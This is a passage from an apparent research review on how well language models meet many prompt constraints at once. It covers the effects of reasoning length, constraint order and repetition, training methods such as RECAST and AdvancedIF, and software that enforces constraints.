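Output format may partly explain some of the lowest scores. Three smaller models that do not mark where their reasoning ends and their answer begins met every constraint on only 8% to 9% of prompts.

Fu and colleagues also report that compliance worsens as the reasoning gets longer, and suggest that a long chain of reasoning separates the instruction from the answer. Difficulty could explain part of this, because harder problems tend to need longer reasoning, and compliance was higher on school maths than on competition problems. However, limiting the length of the reasoning improved compliance but reduced accuracy on the maths. Difficulty cannot explain that improvement in compliance, so long reasoning probably does harm compliance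 in some of these models.

The conflict with ComplexIF may come from the models or from the tasks. On a hard maths problem, a model uses most of its reasoning to find the solution, while on a writing task it can use that reasoning to meet the constraints. An evaluator could test this by varying one model's reasoning effort on both kinds of task.

### Order and repetition

Vasileva shuffled the constraints in every CSE prompt and found that a constraint's position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in whether models met it. This small effect also changed direction between prompt lengths.

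Other studies found larger effects. *Order Matters* (Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which both Vasileva and Kutomanov discuss, reports that rearranging the constraints changed performance by up to 25% and that models did best when the hardest constraints came first. Kutomanov also describes experiments by Li and others with lists of 3 to 20 required words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 included the early words more often, while Llama 3 8B included the late ones more often.

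These findings can all be true. Order effects that differ between models partly cancel out in an average. CSE also tests whether an early or late position helps constraints in general, not whether a hard constraint should precede an easy one. Vasileva's claim that no arrangement of constraints helps is therefore too strong. Putting the hardest constraint first takes no extra work, but an evaluator should confirm that it helps the model being tested.

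There is stronger evidence for repeating the constraints. Restating all of them at the end of a long conversation helped in MMMT-IF, and Mittal found that a reminder at the end of a single prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%.

### Training on constraints

Training can directly raise the rate at which a model meets each constraint, and long lists magnify the gain. With ten independent constraints, raising that rate from 85% to 90% would increase joint success from 20% to 35%, and reaching 95% would increase it to 60%.

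Rewarding models for meeting constraints produced the large IFBench gains described earlier but sometimes lowered answer quality. Kutomanov's review covers two other approaches. RECAST (Guo and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes models on examples with many more constraints than usual, taken from real prompts, which helps them follow complex instructions. AdvancedIF (He and colleagues, 2025) rewards a response only if a judge model finds that it meets every requirement on a list, which raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 points.

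Software can also enforce some constraints for the model. Vasileva points to programs that guarantee certain formats or keywords by restricting which tokens a model may choose. If such a program enforced five of ten constraints without affecting the others, a model that otherwise meets each constraint 85% of the time would succeed on 44% of prompts instead of 20%.

A higher score after training does not show whether the model has become better at combining constraints or only better at following each one alone. To find out, an evaluator would have to test the model on the same base tasks before and after training, varying the number of constraints. If training only improves individual skills, the pass rate with one constraint will rise, but each added constraint will still reduce the pass rate by the same proportion as before.
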